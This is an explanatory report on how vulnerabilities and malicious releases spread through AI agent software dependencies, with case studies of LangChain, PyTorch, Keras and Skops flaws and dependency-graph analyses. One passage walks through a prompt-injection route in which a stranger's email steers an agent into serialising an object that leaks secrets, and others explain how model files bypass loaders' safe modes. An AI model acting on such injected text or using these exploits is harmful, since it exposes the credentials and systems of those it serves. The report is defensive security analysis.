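# How vulnerabilities spread through the dependencies of AI agent software

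## What agent software is built from and what it means for a flaw to spread

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary code carries out the action, such as searching a database, editing a file, or sending an email. Developers take most of this code from packages, which are units of reusable software that other people publish and maintain, and those packages depend on other packages. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that a single mistake or act of sabotage in a small, little-known package can end up in thousands of agents whose developers never chose that package.

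Vulnerabilities also spread through dependencies in ordinary software, and most methods for measuring that spread were developed for it. Agents add some components that the older tools do not check for, and a flaw in an agent can give an attacker access to more than a flaw in ordinary software would.

### The layers of an agent program

A shop might use an agent to read its support email, look up the customer's order and draft a reply. The agent's top layer is the application, which is the shop's own code with its prompts and business rules. The layer below is an agent framework, a library that connects the model to prompts, memory and tools and controls the order of steps. LangChain is a popular framework, and a developer can build a simple agent with it in under ten lines of code. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,399 agent programs from GitHub by searching for five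 frameworks, and 3,823 of the programs used LangChain or its sister project LangGraph.

The framework gets its answers from a model. Many applications send their requests through a model gateway, which translates one request format into those of many providers. LiteLLM is one such gateway. According to its *Getting Started*, it lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface and can also handle retries, budgets and logging. A company that runs a model on its own machines needs an inference server, such as vLLM, which handles many users' requests together. The server needs a model loader, which is code that reads a model file and rebuilds the model in memory. One example is `torch.load`, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

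The agent's tools determine what it can do beyond producing text. A tool library supplies ready-made functions and connectors. For example, `@langchain/community` collects LangChain integrations written by outside contributors. An MCP server offers tools from outside the program, through the open standard that Anthropic launched in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. GitHub's MCP server, for example, lets an agent read code and file bug reports.

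Skills are the newest layer and look the least like software, but they can install software and its dependencies. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at first, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and may then run the scripts. LiteLLM publishes a skill that asks the user which providers to connect, installs the gateway and its dependencies, writes the gateway's configuration and keys, and starts it.

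### Registries, constraints and lock files

Developers publish packages in a registry, a public service that stores each package under a name and a version number. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. If program A uses package B, then B is a dependency of A, and A is a dependent of B. B is a direct dependency if A's developer asked for it by name. If B uses package C, then C is installed too, as a transitive dependency of A.

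Transitive dependencies soon outnumber direct ones. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three AI coding agents write 300 small projects and recorded the packages each one loaded when it ran. The projects typically declared 3 packages and needed 37 on average. The number of dependencies also concerns maintainers of large packages. LiteLLM, for example, now offers `litellm-core`, an edition with fewer mandatory dependencies.

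Packages keep changing, so a dependent has to state which versions it will accept, using a version constraint. For a package S, `S>=1.2` accepts version 1.2 or later, `S<2.0` accepts any version before 2.0, and `S==1.4` accepts only 1.4. Accepting exactly one version is called pinning. Accepting a range, and normally taking the newest version in it, is called floating.

The resolver, a part of the installing program, turns all these constraints into one concrete list of versions. In the example from *Dependency Resolution*, a page in the documentation for pip, Python's standard installer, a user asks for a package called `tea`, which needs a `spoon` and a `cup`. The resolver takes the newest version of each, finds that the cup is incompatible with the spoon, and tries older cups until one fits. If none fits, it reports the conflict. The preference for new versions is a fixed rule, which pip's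 *More on Dependency Resolution* sets out. It matters for security because a program that lets its dependency versions float will install whatever its suppliers published last, whether that is a fix or malicious code.

The same request can therefore install different software on different days. To prevent this, developers keep a lock file, which records the exact version the resolver chose for every direct and transitive dependency. The *pylock.toml Specification* in the Python Packaging User Guide defines Python's standard format, which also records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. An installer that works from the lock file installs the recorded versions even when newer ones are available.

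### An example graph

A dependency graph shows packages as points, with arrows from each package to the packages it depends on. In the graph below, the shop's application has three direct dependencies, and all three use package S.

```
                    application
                  /      |      \
                 v       v       v
          framework   gateway   tool library
                 \       |       /
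                  v      v      v
                         S
         (versions below 1.5 are flawed)
```

S is a serialisation package. It turns objects in a program's memory into bytes that the program can store or send, and turns such bytes back into objects. The second step, deserialisation, is dangerous in some formats because the bytes can contain instructions that run while the program rebuilds the object. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) counts nine public flaws of this type in model loading alone, across five real AI infrastructure projects.

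Suppose that the framework, the gateway and the tool library all accept `S>=1.2`, and that the newest version of S is 1.6. A fresh installation gets 1.6 and is safe. Now suppose the tool library's maintainer pins `S==1.4`, perhaps because 1.5 broke something. A Python installation can hold only one version of a package at a time, so the resolver installs 1.4 for all three. The whole program now runs flawed code, even though the framework and the gateway would have accepted the repaired version and the application's developer never mentioned S. npm can install several versions side by side, so there the flaw might stay inside the tool library. A lock file from before the repair also keeps 1.4 in place, even when every constraint allows 1.6.

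Real agents also have parts that this kind of graph leaves out, such as MCP servers. An application lists its Python packages in a file that scanners can find, but *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that MCP servers have no standard configuration file to scan and no vulnerability database to check against.

### Three things that studies call propagation

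A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that an attacker can exploit under some conditions. Once it is known, an advisory usually announces it and lists the affected versions, often with a standard identifier called a CVE number. Researchers then measure how far the flaw has "propagated", a word they use for at least three different things.

The loosest sense of spread is presence, which means that a package with a known flaw appears somewhere in the dependency graph. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) uses this sense, following common CVEs through the levels of npm packages' dependency networks. Presence is the easiest to count, but even it can't always be counted. In *What Is Under the Hood?*, Tamanna and Uddin (2026) ran a standard scanner over 904 repositories of construction software and could complete the assessment for only 494.

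Installation is a stricter test, because the resolver must have picked a flawed version, and a constraint that merely allows one doesn't show that it did. *PyPitfall* (2025) analyzed 378,573 PyPI packages and found that 4,655 had constraints that forced a known vulnerable version. Another 141,044 allowed a vulnerable version but also allowed others. How many users of this second group run flawed code depends on when they installed and which versions their lock files pin. The true figure could therefore be almost anywhere between a little over 1% of the packages and nearly 40%, which is the share that could install a vulnerable version.

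In the strictest sense, a flaw spreads only where it is reachable, meaning that an attacker's input can get to the flawed code in the installed version. In the example graph, the gateway might use S only to write its own logs, while the tool library uses S to process files it has downloaded from strangers. Both have S 1.4 installed, but an attacker can exploit the flaw only through the tool library.

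Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, worked out the complete set of dependencies for about three million package versions from Maven Central, the main Java registry. About 1.1 million had a version with a known vulnerability somewhere in that set, and only 31% of these had it in a direct dependency. They then built call graphs, which map which functions can call which, and looked for a path from each package into the flawed functions. They found one for 1.2% of the 1.1 million.

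The gap between how many package versions seem affected and how many have a path to the flawed code also varies widely. One flaw in `netty-codec-http`, a networking package, seemed to affect 142,177 package versions, but only 90 had a path to the flawed code. A flaw in `dom4j`, which handles XML files, seemed to affect 47,820, and 1,438 had a path. Ranking the two flaws by presence or installation would wrongly put the `netty-codec-http` flaw first for repair.

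The 1.2% figure comes from Java in 2021 and 2022 and may not hold for agent software. Most agent software is Python or JavaScript, where it is harder to tell from the code alone which function will call which. Mir and colleagues also identified flawed functions from the changes that fixed them, so their method cannot trace a flaw whose fix they could not find. But a path to a flaw in a call graph does not show that an attacker can exploit it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) notes that exploitation may also depend on configuration and environment. In an example from *SCARVA* (2026), the database MongoDB contains vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli, and a path leads to it, but MongoDB's default settings never select it.

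So each count is normally smaller than the one before it, often by a factor of ten or more. Copied code is the main exception. If a developer pastes the source of S 1.4 into another package, installing that package also installs the flaw, even though S does not appear in the graph.

### Vulnerabilities and malicious releases

So far the flaw in S has been an accident. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) divides the life of such a flaw into introduction, discovery, fixing and disclosure. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, which found that flaws often take more than three years to surface and that more than half have no fix when they become public. Even after a fix is released, dependents go on using the old version for a time. Researchers call the distance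 between the version in use and the newest suitable version technical lag. The remedy for an accidental flaw is to update, and the harm lasts until dependents do so.

A malicious release instead puts the danger in the newest version. An attacker gains the ability to publish S, for instance by stealing a maintainer's password, and releases a version 1.7 containing harmful code. (Fake packages registered under misspelt names are a different attack, because the victim has to request the wrong package.) The danger is greatest in the first hours or days, before anyone notices and the registry removes the release, and it affects people who update promptly.

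The drop from installation to reachability also doesn't apply to malicious releases. Most programs that install a package with an accidental vulnerability never run the vulnerable code. An attacker, however, chooses where to put the malicious code, usually somewhere that runs when the package is installed or first loaded, so installing the package is usually enough.

Both cases can happen to the same package within a few months, and the same habit has opposite results:

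| How the application gets S | Accidental flaw in versions below 1.5 | Malicious version 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Floats, and reinstalls every day | Gets the repair within a day of its release | Gets the attack within a day of its release |
| Pinned to 1.4 | Stays vulnerable until someone changes the pin | Unaffected |
| Pinned to 1.6 | Safe from this flaw | Unaffected |

The last row looks like the answer, but 1.6 is a good choice only until somebody discovers the next flaw in it.

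### Why agents raise the stakes

All of this also applies to ordinary software, such as a payroll system, but agents add complications. They hold credentials. The support agent needs access to the mailbox and the order database, and its gateway holds keys for every model provider the shop pays. Code that runs inside the gateway, including S, can generally read those keys. Agents also run commands. A coding agent may install packages during a task without anyone watching, and a skill may include instructions to do so.

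An attacker who wants to reach a flaw in a program has to find an input that leads to it. In an agent, that input may be text in an email, web page or document from a stranger, because the model may pass parts of what it reads to a tool as arguments. Wang and colleagues found that 238 of the 5,399 programs they studied (4.4%) had routes by which text in a prompt could influence a call to a sensitive tool. These tools most often sent data outside the program; others accessed files or ran commands. The researchers analyzed what each program's structure permits and did not test whether a model would act on an attacker's text.

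A flaw in a library may also have effects that an ordinary security scan doesn't check for. If S corrupts a tool's result, the model reads the corrupted text and acts on it. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) examines how far the effect of a known library flaw carries through the rest of the agent. A route in the opposite direction, from the agent's input to the flawed library, seems to be rare so far. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) confirmed such a route in 47 of 1,555 skills with a vulnerable dependency.

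## How flaws arise in agent frameworks and model loaders

Unsafe deserialisation recurs in both agent frameworks and model loaders. It happens when a program treats part of the saved data it loads as instructions, so anyone who can write that part can influence what the program does.

Spreadsheets have a mild form of the same problem. A spreadsheet program treats a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so a customer who types an equals sign at the start of their name can make the shop's spreadsheet run a formula. The fix is to escape the text, which means adding a mark (here an apostrophe) so that the program treats the rest of the cell as plain text. LangChain did not escape text in one important place.

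### LangChain's reserved key

A program built on LangChain often has to turn its objects into text and back, for example to keep a conversation's history, cache a model's answer, or stream results while the agent is still working. In the `langchain-core` package, `dumps()` and `dumpd()` serialise an object, and `load()` and `loads()` rebuild it.

The saved form consists of dictionaries, which are sets of named values, often nested inside one another. Some describe LangChain objects, such as a chat message or a prompt template, and others hold ordinary data, such as a customer's order number. LangChain tells them apart by a reserved key, `lc`. When the loader finds a dictionary with that key, it builds the object the dictionary describes.

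One kind of object is a secret, such as a password or API key. Developers don't want secrets in their saved files, so LangChain saves only the name of the environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program, that holds the secret. The loader can then look up the value.

The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, was in the saving step. According to LangChain's own advisory of 23 December 2025, which GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) reproduces, `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained an `lc` key. If an attacker got such a dictionary into the program's data, its saved form looked just like a LangChain object, and the loader built it. In the shop's support agent, this could happen as follows:

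1. A stranger sends the shop an email with text designed to steer the model.
2. The model's response includes extra fields, one of which contains the reserved key. LangChain stores these fields with the message.
3. The application serialises the message, perhaps while streaming it, and the key passes through unescaped.
4. The application loads the message again, and LangChain builds whatever object the stranger described.

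That object could be a secret, because the loader looked up environment variables by default. It could also be an instance of any serialisable class from three LangChain packages, created with values the attacker chose. Some of these classes make network requests or access files when instantiated. The loader already blocked classes from anywhere else, which limited the damage, but the advisory also warns that Jinja2 templates, which LangChain can load, can run arbitrary Python code.

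The application was loading data that it had saved itself, so the usual security advice not to load data from untrusted sources would not have helped.

Whether an application with the flawed version installed was exploitable depended on how it used that version. The advisory lists twelve patterns of use that expose an application, including streaming events with version 1 of the `astream_events` function, though version 2 is safe.

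LangChain fixed the flaw in `langchain-core` 0.3.81 for the older series and 1.2.5 for the newer one. Both releases escape the reserved key and make the loader stricter. By default, the loader now accepts only a short list of classes, no longer looks up secrets, and blocks Jinja2 templates. Most applications need no changes, but those that save custom classes must now name those classes when loading them.

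LangChain's JavaScript edition had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), a record in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 as the fixed versions of `@langchain/core`. The Python and JavaScript packages share a design, but neither depends on the other, so nobody could have found the second flaw by tracing the first through a dependency graph.

The December repair was also incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), published the following May, describes older parts of the framework that still called the loader with the widest list of permitted classes. A separate mistake in the check for secrets let some attacker-written dictionaries avoid the new escaping. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix both problems. The conditions for an attack are narrower this time, since the application must accept structured data from an untrusted source and pass it on without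 checking its format. Even so, a team that pinned 1.2.5 in December for the repair would have needed to update again in May.

### How loading a model can run code

A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in large tables called tensors. Loading the file can be dangerous because of the formats developers use to store these tables.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a small program. It contains instructions such as "make a list", "put this number in it", and "import this function and call it with these values". Pickle needs the last kind because rebuilding an object often requires calling a function, but it doesn't limit which function the file can name. An attacker can write a model file that calls Python's function for running operating-system commands, and the command runs while the model is loading.

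*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) examined how five popular machine-learning frameworks recommend saving models. Each framework had at least one format that by design lets a model run arbitrary code. These formats are convenient because a single file holds everything the user needs, including the model's structure and any custom code.

PyTorch addresses this problem with a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, in which `torch.load` still reads a pickle file but accepts only tensors and simple values such as numbers and text, and blocks all other imports. PyTorch made this mode the default in version 2.6.

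The safetensors format, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, goes further and removes the instructions altogether. A safetensors file begins with a list of each tensor's name, size and position, and the rest is numbers. The file cannot specify a function for the loader to call.

Neither method supplies the code that turns the weights into a working model. For a well-known type of model, that code is already in an installed library. For a new or unusual one, the model's author may publish Python files next to the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models, downloads and runs those files if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. A developer can therefore pick the safest file format and still run a stranger's code. Digregorio and colleagues say that weights-only formats shift the trust problem to whoever supplies the model's code.

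ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, avoids this by describing a model as a series of operations from a fixed list. The loader needs no extra code from the model's author, so an attacker has few ways to exploit it. ONNX is less flexible, however. It suits running a finished model much better than training one, and many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it.

### Safe modes that failed

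PyTorch's documentation described loading with `weights_only=True` as safe. A researcher reported that a model file could run commands even in this mode, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*. The flaw affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025).

A second flaw in the same mode followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the restricted reader did not check some of its permitted instructions closely enough. A file could apply a dictionary operation to something that was not a dictionary, or declare a different amount of data from what it contained. Either could corrupt the program's memory and possibly let an attacker run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), three days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation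 but rated the potential technical impact as "total".

Other loaders try to protect users while still restoring a complete model from one file, which is harder. Keras, a library for building neural networks, stores a model's structure as JSON, a plain-text data format. Its safe mode, on by default, blocks a type of layer that can contain Python code. Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, also uses JSON and asks the user to approve any type of object it doesn't already trust. Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of both and found six flaws, each of which let a model file run code of their choice:

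| Loader | Flaw | How a file got past the protection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | It named an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras imported and called it | Keras 3.9 imports only from a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9906 | It used one of Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | Keras accepts only its own saveable classes and blocks some internal functions |
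| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | It was in the older HDF5 format, for which Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting | Keras 3.11.3 applies safe mode to HDF5 files too |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | It reached dangerous functions through the attributes of a harmless object | Skops 0.12.0 also shows the user those attributes |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | It gave a harmless module name to the check, but Skops ignored that name when loading | Skops 0.12.0 requires the correct module name |
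| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | It was not in the Skops format, so one Skops function loaded it as a pickle without warning | Skops 0.13.0 does this only with the user's permission |

A JSON file contains no instructions, but it can contain the name of a function. If the loader looks up that name and calls the function, the file is as dangerous as a pickle file. Something very similar happened in LangChain, where the loader built objects from descriptions in plain data.

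The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first. That fix limited imports to a few trusted modules, mainly Keras's own, but the researchers found functions inside Keras that were useful to an attacker. When they reported the third flaw, Google's security team, which coordinates reports for Keras, declined to treat it as a security problem. The team no longer considered safe mode a reliable barrier and told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras maintainers fixed the flaw anyway.

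Both decisions seem reasonable. Google's view fits the record, since a loader that can rebuild almost any model inevitably gives an attacker many options. But many users assume from the name "safe mode" that loading a model is safe. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 44 of 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models worried about code execution when they saw Keras code with safe mode off, and only 8 did when it was on. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but such a large drop suggests the setting affects which files people are willing to load.

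PyTorch's weights-only mode had less to protect because it only needs to restore numbers, but it still failed twice in under a year. A weights-only file from a stranger is a much smaller risk than an unrestricted pickle if the loader is up to date.

### What public advisories show

These cases come from a few well-known packages. Two larger collections give an idea of how common such flaws are.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, gathered 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects for building and running language-model software. Unsafe deserialisation accounted for 27 of them, including CVE-2023-6730, in which Transformers loaded an untrusted model through pickle. Another 133 were injection flaws, in which a program passes text to something that runs it, such as a command line, a database or a web browser. In both groups, a program treats data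 as instructions, and together they make up about 30% of the total.

Path traversal was almost as common as injection, with 130 cases. An attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended folder, and so reads or overwrites other files.

Most of these mistakes have long been familiar from web security, but 28 of the injection flaws arose because a program trusted a language model's output. One was in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. To answer questions about a table, LlamaIndex used a model to write Python code and then ran it, so an attacker who could influence the prompt could also influence the code.

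Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 300 (56.7%) had a fix. Wang and colleagues found that 24 of these fixes, or 8%, were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. For example, LlamaIndex's first fix rejected generated code that contained certain patterns, such as underscores in names, but an attacker could get past it by writing code without them. The rate of failed fixes is probably higher than 8%, because the researchers could count only the failures that someone had reported.

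The study is less informative about which kinds of software are most dangerous. User-facing applications had 210 of the vulnerabilities, orchestration frameworks such as LangChain had 33, and model gateways had 10. But about two-thirds of the reports that the researchers examined in the last stage of selection came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software, so the totals partly reflect where those people chose to look.

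*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* examined a later set of 295 GitHub advisories, from January 2025 to January 2026. It found code injection in 24 of them, and unsafe deserialisation and command injection in 22 each. It found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models. About 80% of the advisories had a fix when the researchers collected them, compared with 56.7% in the earlier study. This is weak evidence that maintainers have improved, because projects often publish a GitHub advisory only once a fix is ready.

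Language models do change how an attacker gets to these ordinary mistakes. The researchers read 100 of the advisories closely and found prompt injection, meaning text that manipulates a model, in 18. Seven of the 100 combined manipulated prompts, careless handling of the model's output, and an agent with too much power to act. GitHub's records have no field for these problems, so a security team that sorts advisories by type of coding mistake would miss them. The researchers selected the advisories by keyword, so 35 of the 295 concerned packages that have little to do with language models.

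The main count for 2026 comes from *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, which Costa wrote for the security firm Safety. Costa analyzed 1,352 advisories for Python packages from the first half of the year, using GitHub's public database. The share that affected AI tools rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Safety sells a vulnerability database, so it benefits if customers find public databases alarming or incomplete.

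One agent framework, PraisonAI, had 120 of the 347 AI advisories, 38 of them published on a single day. When Costa left it out, the monthly number of advisories still rose from 16 to 47. The increase in published flaws therefore looks real, but it may reflect researchers searching AI software harder rather than the software becoming less secure. PraisonAI's maintainers had released fixes for all 120 of its advisories, which is better than having undiscovered flaws.

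Costa's figures also suggest that unsafe loading is a fairly small part of the problem in newer AI tools. Roughly a third of the flaws in these tools involved access control, which restricting pickle files would not fix. For example, an agent's web interface didn't check who was sending it commands.

Repeating such a count by advisory number could put some flaws in the wrong year. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) describes the LangChain flaw of December 2025, but it has a 2026 number because the Python advisory database did not add it until 29 June 2026.

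The same record also omits some affected versions. It lists those before 0.3.81 but not the newer series from 1.0.0 up to the fix in 1.2.5, so a scanner that relied on this record alone would miss a vulnerable copy of version 1.2.4. One record for PyTorch's January 2026 flaw lists it under the package name `pytorch`, but the package people install is `torch`, which has a separate record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). Good scanners combine several sources because a single record may omit affected versions or use a different package name.

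### Models that scanners have flagged

Advisories cover flaws in the loader, but a program can also download a dangerous model file through a loader that works as its developers intended. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and uses several scanners to look for suspicious ones.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public software for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found the names of 3,757 models (22.1%) on GitHub, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

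Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models, training them further for particular purposes, to make 419 derivatives. Repositories that mentioned flagged models had produced 185 packages, mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Another 1,239 applications on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service, referred to at least one flagged model.

The most widely used flagged model, apart from those made for testing, classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and the researchers found it in 449 repositories. One belongs to Activepieces, an automation tool that includes the model in a plug-in and publishes container images built from the same code. The model also had 24 derivatives, only four of which had switched to safetensors. This kind of inheritance is easy to miss because a derivative has a new name and author,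 and a package scanner would not normally check its parent model.

Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how developers load these models. They turned each file into a graph of its operations and searched for patterns that recur around the name of a flagged model. None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether its file had changed. Some programs did test a condition before loading, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on the disk. Because the method looks for common patterns, it could miss a check that only a few projects use, but the result is still good evidence that such checks are unusual.

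The number of references overstates the danger, though, because a program may mention a model without loading it. The flagged model with the most references (976 in 350 repositories) is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

A flag is also weak evidence of malicious intent. By April 2025, according to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A separate three-month monitoring effort on Hugging Face found 91 malicious models. The two counts can't be compared directly because they use different methods and periods, but they suggest that most flags point to a risky format or feature and that actual attacks are much rarer.

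Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners by uploading, with Hugging Face's permission, files that exploited the six flaws they had found, along with some harmless models for comparison. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then. Hugging Face labelled three of the six dangerous files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one scan never finished. Both files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners could read. Hugging Face also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a custom layer, even though the layer did nothing.

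The test was small and used files that the researchers had designed to get past a loader's protections, so it can't give a general error rate. But it shows that the labels can mark unsafe files as safe and safe files as unsafe. A mistaken "Safe" label is more worrying, because it may mean only that no scanner could interpret the file. A "not checked" label from Hugging Face would be more useful for such files.

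Nguyen and colleagues also made a narrower count that comes closer to real risk. For 289 flagged models, they looked for code that loads the model in a way that matches the reported danger, such as passing a flagged pickle file to a function that can read pickles. They found 554 such places. In 272 of them, the developer used a convenience function with no protection against unsafe deserialisation. In another 261, a protective setting existed but the developer had turned it off or left it unset. They also found 48 places where the code set `trust_remote_code=True`.

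A call that omits a safety setting uses the library's default, which may be safe. The 554 places include 16 calls to Keras that do not mention safe mode, although Keras has it on by default for its current format. In PyTorch, a call to `torch.load` that omits `weights_only` uses the restricted reader in version 2.6 or later and the unrestricted one in version 2.5. The same line of code can therefore block a malicious file on one machine and run it on another, depending on which version of PyTorch the resolver picked.

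## The shape of the dependency graph and how far one flaw can reach

Many programs that contain a flawed framework or model loader got it through another package. To estimate how many programs a flaw could affect, researchers treat a registry as one dependency graph and trace it backwards from the flawed package to the packages that depend on it, then to the packages that depend on those, and so on. Most packages have no dependents, so a flaw in one of them doesn't spread to other packages, but a flaw in one of the few popular packages can reach thousands.

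### Finding every package a flaw can reach

The affected set of a flaw is every package from which a path of arrows leads to a vulnerable version. A standard algorithm called breadth-first search finds this set one layer at a time:

1. Reverse every arrow, so that it runs from a dependency to its dependent.
2. Mark the vulnerable version and put it in a queue.
3. Take the next package from the queue and look up its direct dependents. Mark those that have no mark yet and add them to the end of the queue.
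4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty. The marked packages are the affected set.

In the example graph from the first section, where the shop's application has S 1.4 installed, the search runs like this:

| Taken from the queue | Direct dependents | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| S 1.4 | framework, gateway, tool library | all three (layer 1) |
| framework | application | application (layer 2) |
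| gateway | application | none |
| tool library | application | none |
| application | none | none |

The flaw reaches four packages besides S itself. Three paths lead from the application to S, but the marks keep the search from counting the application more than once. They also stop the search from running forever when packages depend on each other in a circle. The search handles each package and each arrow at most once, so it is fast even on a registry with millions of packages, but working out the correct arrows is much harder.

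Ideally, each point in the graph is one version of a package. S 1.4 and S 1.6 are then separate points, and the search starts only from 1.4. If a study draws a single point for all versions of S, the search marks all four packages even when they all use the repaired 1.6.

### Hubs and bridges

The simplest measure of a package's importance is its number of dependents. S has three direct dependents, whose maintainers may each have to test a new version or change a constraint when S releases a fix. S has four dependents in total, including indirect ones, so a flaw in S could reach four packages. A package with very many dependents is called a hub.

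Betweenness measures how often a package lies on the shortest paths between other packages. For a package v, it is:

```
betweenness(v) = sum, over all pairs of other packages s and t, of

                 shortest paths from s to t that pass through v
                 ----------------------------------------------
                         all shortest paths from s to t
```

In the example, the application and S are the only pair with other packages between them. Three equally short paths connect them, so the framework, the gateway and the tool library score 1/3 each. S has the most dependents but scores 0 because no path continues beyond it.

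A package has high betweenness when many others get their dependencies through it. Suppose a thousand applications used S only through the tool library. The library's maintainer could protect all of them by requiring S 1.5 or later, or leave them all exposed by keeping the pin at 1.4. We can therefore use the number of dependents to find where a new flaw would do the most harm, and betweenness to find which packages could keep a fix from reaching others.

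### A survey of 15,725 AI packages

The main study of this kind for AI software is *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain* (April 2025). Hu, Wang and colleagues searched PyPI and npm for terms such as "LLM", "chatbot" and "agent" and found 44,303 packages. They used a language model to pick out the relevant ones and checked the unclear cases by hand, which left 15,725 packages with 10,402 links between them. They matched 180 known vulnerabilities to these packages.

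Only 843 of the packages, about 5%, had any dependents in the graph. The largest hub was `openai`, which programs use to call OpenAI's models. It had 1,891 direct dependents and reached about 2,485 packages over several layers of dependencies. The next largest were `pandas`, a library for working with tables of data, with 1,864 direct dependents, and Hugging Face's `transformers`, with 1,043.

These numbers measure how far a flaw in a hub could spread. Hu and colleagues traced an actual flaw, CVE-2023-6730, the unsafe use of pickle in the Transformers library, and found that it reached 1,336 packages, or 8.5% of those surveyed.

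The graph also contained 6,895 diamonds, in which two paths lead from one package to the same dependency. The example graph has three, one for each pair of packages in its middle row. Diamonds make repairs harder because a developer who removes a flawed dependency from one path still gets it through the other.

The study's list of bridges is less useful. The top-ranked package, `language-model-toolkit`, has a betweenness of 85,891 but only two links. It could hardly score that high if paths had to follow the arrows, so the researchers probably ignored the arrows' direction. In that case, a "bridge" may be a package that uses libraries from two otherwise separate groups. A flaw can't cross such a bridge, because flaws spread from a dependency to its dependents, not from a dependent to its other dependencies.

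### Why the average is misleading

Hu and colleagues also counted how many packages each vulnerability affected at each layer:

| Layer | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The study seems to number its layers differently from the search above. Transformers had 1,043 direct dependents, which equals the maximum for layer 2 and is far above the maximum for layer 1. So layer 1 probably holds the packages or versions that a vulnerability affects directly, and layer 2 their direct dependents.

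At layer 2, the mean number of packages a flaw reached is 28 times the median. A few flaws in hubs can produce such a gap. For example, if 13 of every 100 flaws reached 1,043 packages each and the other 87 reached 5 each, the median would be 5 and the mean about 140, close to the real figures. So the typical flaw reached about five packages at this layer, and hardly any reached a number near the mean.

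The study counts every vulnerability separately, so a hub with ten advisories adds ten large numbers to the average, which widens the gap. At layer 4, the median and the maximum are both 82, so at least half of the flaws counted there reached exactly 82 packages. This may be because several of them are in the same package.

The means also cannot be added up to get the total reach of an average flaw, because the lower rows of the table seem to cover only the flaws that reached those layers. In 92% of the dependency trees in the study, the longest path had three steps or fewer, so most flaws probably never reached layer 4. If the study had counted those flaws as zeros, the median for layer 4 could hardly be 82.

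The mean is still useful for estimating the total repair work across all AI packages. But a team that has just received an advisory needs to know which other packages the flawed one affects, and there could be none or a thousand.

### How the method could bias the results

The keyword search probably underestimates how far flaws reach. The researchers added a missing dependency to the graph only if it was related to language models, so a path that runs through an ordinary networking library can be missing from the graph. The survey also leaves out programs not published in a registry, such as the shop's support agent.

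The choice of vulnerabilities has the opposite effect. Of the 180, 148 came from the bounty site huntr, whose contributors have good reason to look at well-known projects. Those projects tend to have more dependents, so a flaw in a randomly chosen AI package would have a smaller reach on average.

Nearly two-thirds of the packages (9,872) had no link to any other package in the survey. Some are probably small projects that nobody reuses. Others may have links that the researchers' data lacked, which would make the measured reach too low. Counting unlinked packages also lowers the share that a flaw appears to reach. The 1,336 packages that CVE-2023-6730 reached are 8.5% of all packages but 23% of those with at least one link.

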